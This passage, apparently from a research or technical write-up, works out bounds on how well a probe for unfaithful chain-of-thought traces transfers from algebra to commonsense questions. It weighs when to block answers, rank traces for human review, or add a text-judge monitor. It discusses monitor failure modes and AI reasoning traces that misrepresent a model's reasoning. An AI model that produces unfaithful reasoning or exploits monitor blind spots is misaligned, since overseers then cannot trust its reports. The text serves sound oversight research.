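Suppose the developer can defend the diagram for hard questions, so that the shares of 80% and 10% carry over. But on easy commonsense questions, the model may recall a fact instead of reasoning, so the algebra shares may not hold. The developer keeps the known parts and bounds the unknown ones, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* does for the expected results of actions. If the share of unfaithful traces in each easy group could be anything from 0 to 100%, precision lies between 80/200 and 180/200. Recall is lowest, at 80/700, if no flagged easy trace is unfaithful and every unflagged one is.

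| Assumption about easy questions | Precision | Recall | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as on algebra | 70% | 74% | 0.83 |
| Any shares at all | 40–90% | 11–90% | 0.36–0.94 |
| Within 10 points of algebra | 65–75% | 54–88% | 0.72–0.91 |
| Within 10 points, plus 100 labels | 65–75% | 62–85% | 0.77–0.90 |

Without an assumption about easy questions, the probe could be anything from excellent to worse than guessing. A ten-point limit makes the bounds useful, but the developer has to justify it. Differences among labelled source families give some idea of a reasonable limit, though a new family may exceed it.

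The last row adds 100 labels for randomly chosen traces from the largest group, the easy unflagged ones. If 4 are unfaithful, the share in that group is probably between about 1% and 10%, which raises the lowest possible recall from 54% to 62%. Labels for flagged traces would narrow the range for precision more.

These ranges treat the algebra shares and the group sizes as known exactly. With finite samples, the developer should widen the ranges by the sampling error. Adding features would make the diagram easier to defend but leave fewer traces in each group, since four yes/no features already give 16 groups for each range of scores, and five give 32.

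### Choosing what to do with the probe

*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) uses bounds from other environments to guide which actions an agent tries in a new one. The developer's choice is simpler, because there are only a few ways to use a probe. It helps to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before computing any bounds, so that the bounds don't influence the weights.

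Blocking flagged answers automatically requires a high enough precision. If blocking a faithful answer costs *a* and letting an unfaithful one through costs *b*, blocking pays on average when

precision > a / (a + b)

If precision is at least 65% in every target the developer considers possible, this holds in all of them as long as *a* is less than about 1.9 times *b*. If precision could be as low as 40%, *a* must be less than two thirds of *b*. Where wrongly blocking an answer does a lot of harm, the probe in the example isn't good enough to block answers without human review.

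The probe may still be good enough to rank traces for review. A false alarm then only wastes a reviewer's time, so the probe is useful if the traces it flags include more unfaithful ones than a random sample of the same size would. Under the ten-point limit, at least 65% of flagged traces are unfaithful, compared with at most 26% of all traces. With no limit, the worst case is 40% of flagged traces and 70% of all traces, and reviewers would do better to pick traces at random. Either way, reviewers should also check some unflagged traces.

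If the worst-case recall is too low, the developer can add a text judge, a language model that reads the trace, and flag whatever either the probe or the judge flags. In Angdembay and colleagues' data, a text judge did best on traces with right answers, while Llama's hint probe transferred detectably only to traces with wrong ones. But the guaranteed gain is small unless the developer knows how much the two detectors overlap. Suppose the probe catches at least 54% of unfaithful traces and flags at most 9% of faithful ones, while the judge catches at least 60% and flags at most 10%. Together they are guaranteed to catch only 60%, because the judge might already catch everything the probe does, and they could flag up to 19% of faithful traces. The judge's figures also come from an earlier task, so they need the same scrutiny as the probe's.

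The developer should withhold the probe if it could be worse than random review and the labels the developer can afford would not settle whether it is. This worst-case standard is cautious, and the probe might still work well, so it makes sense to keep recording its scores without acting on them. The developer can then compare those scores with commonsense labels once some arrive.
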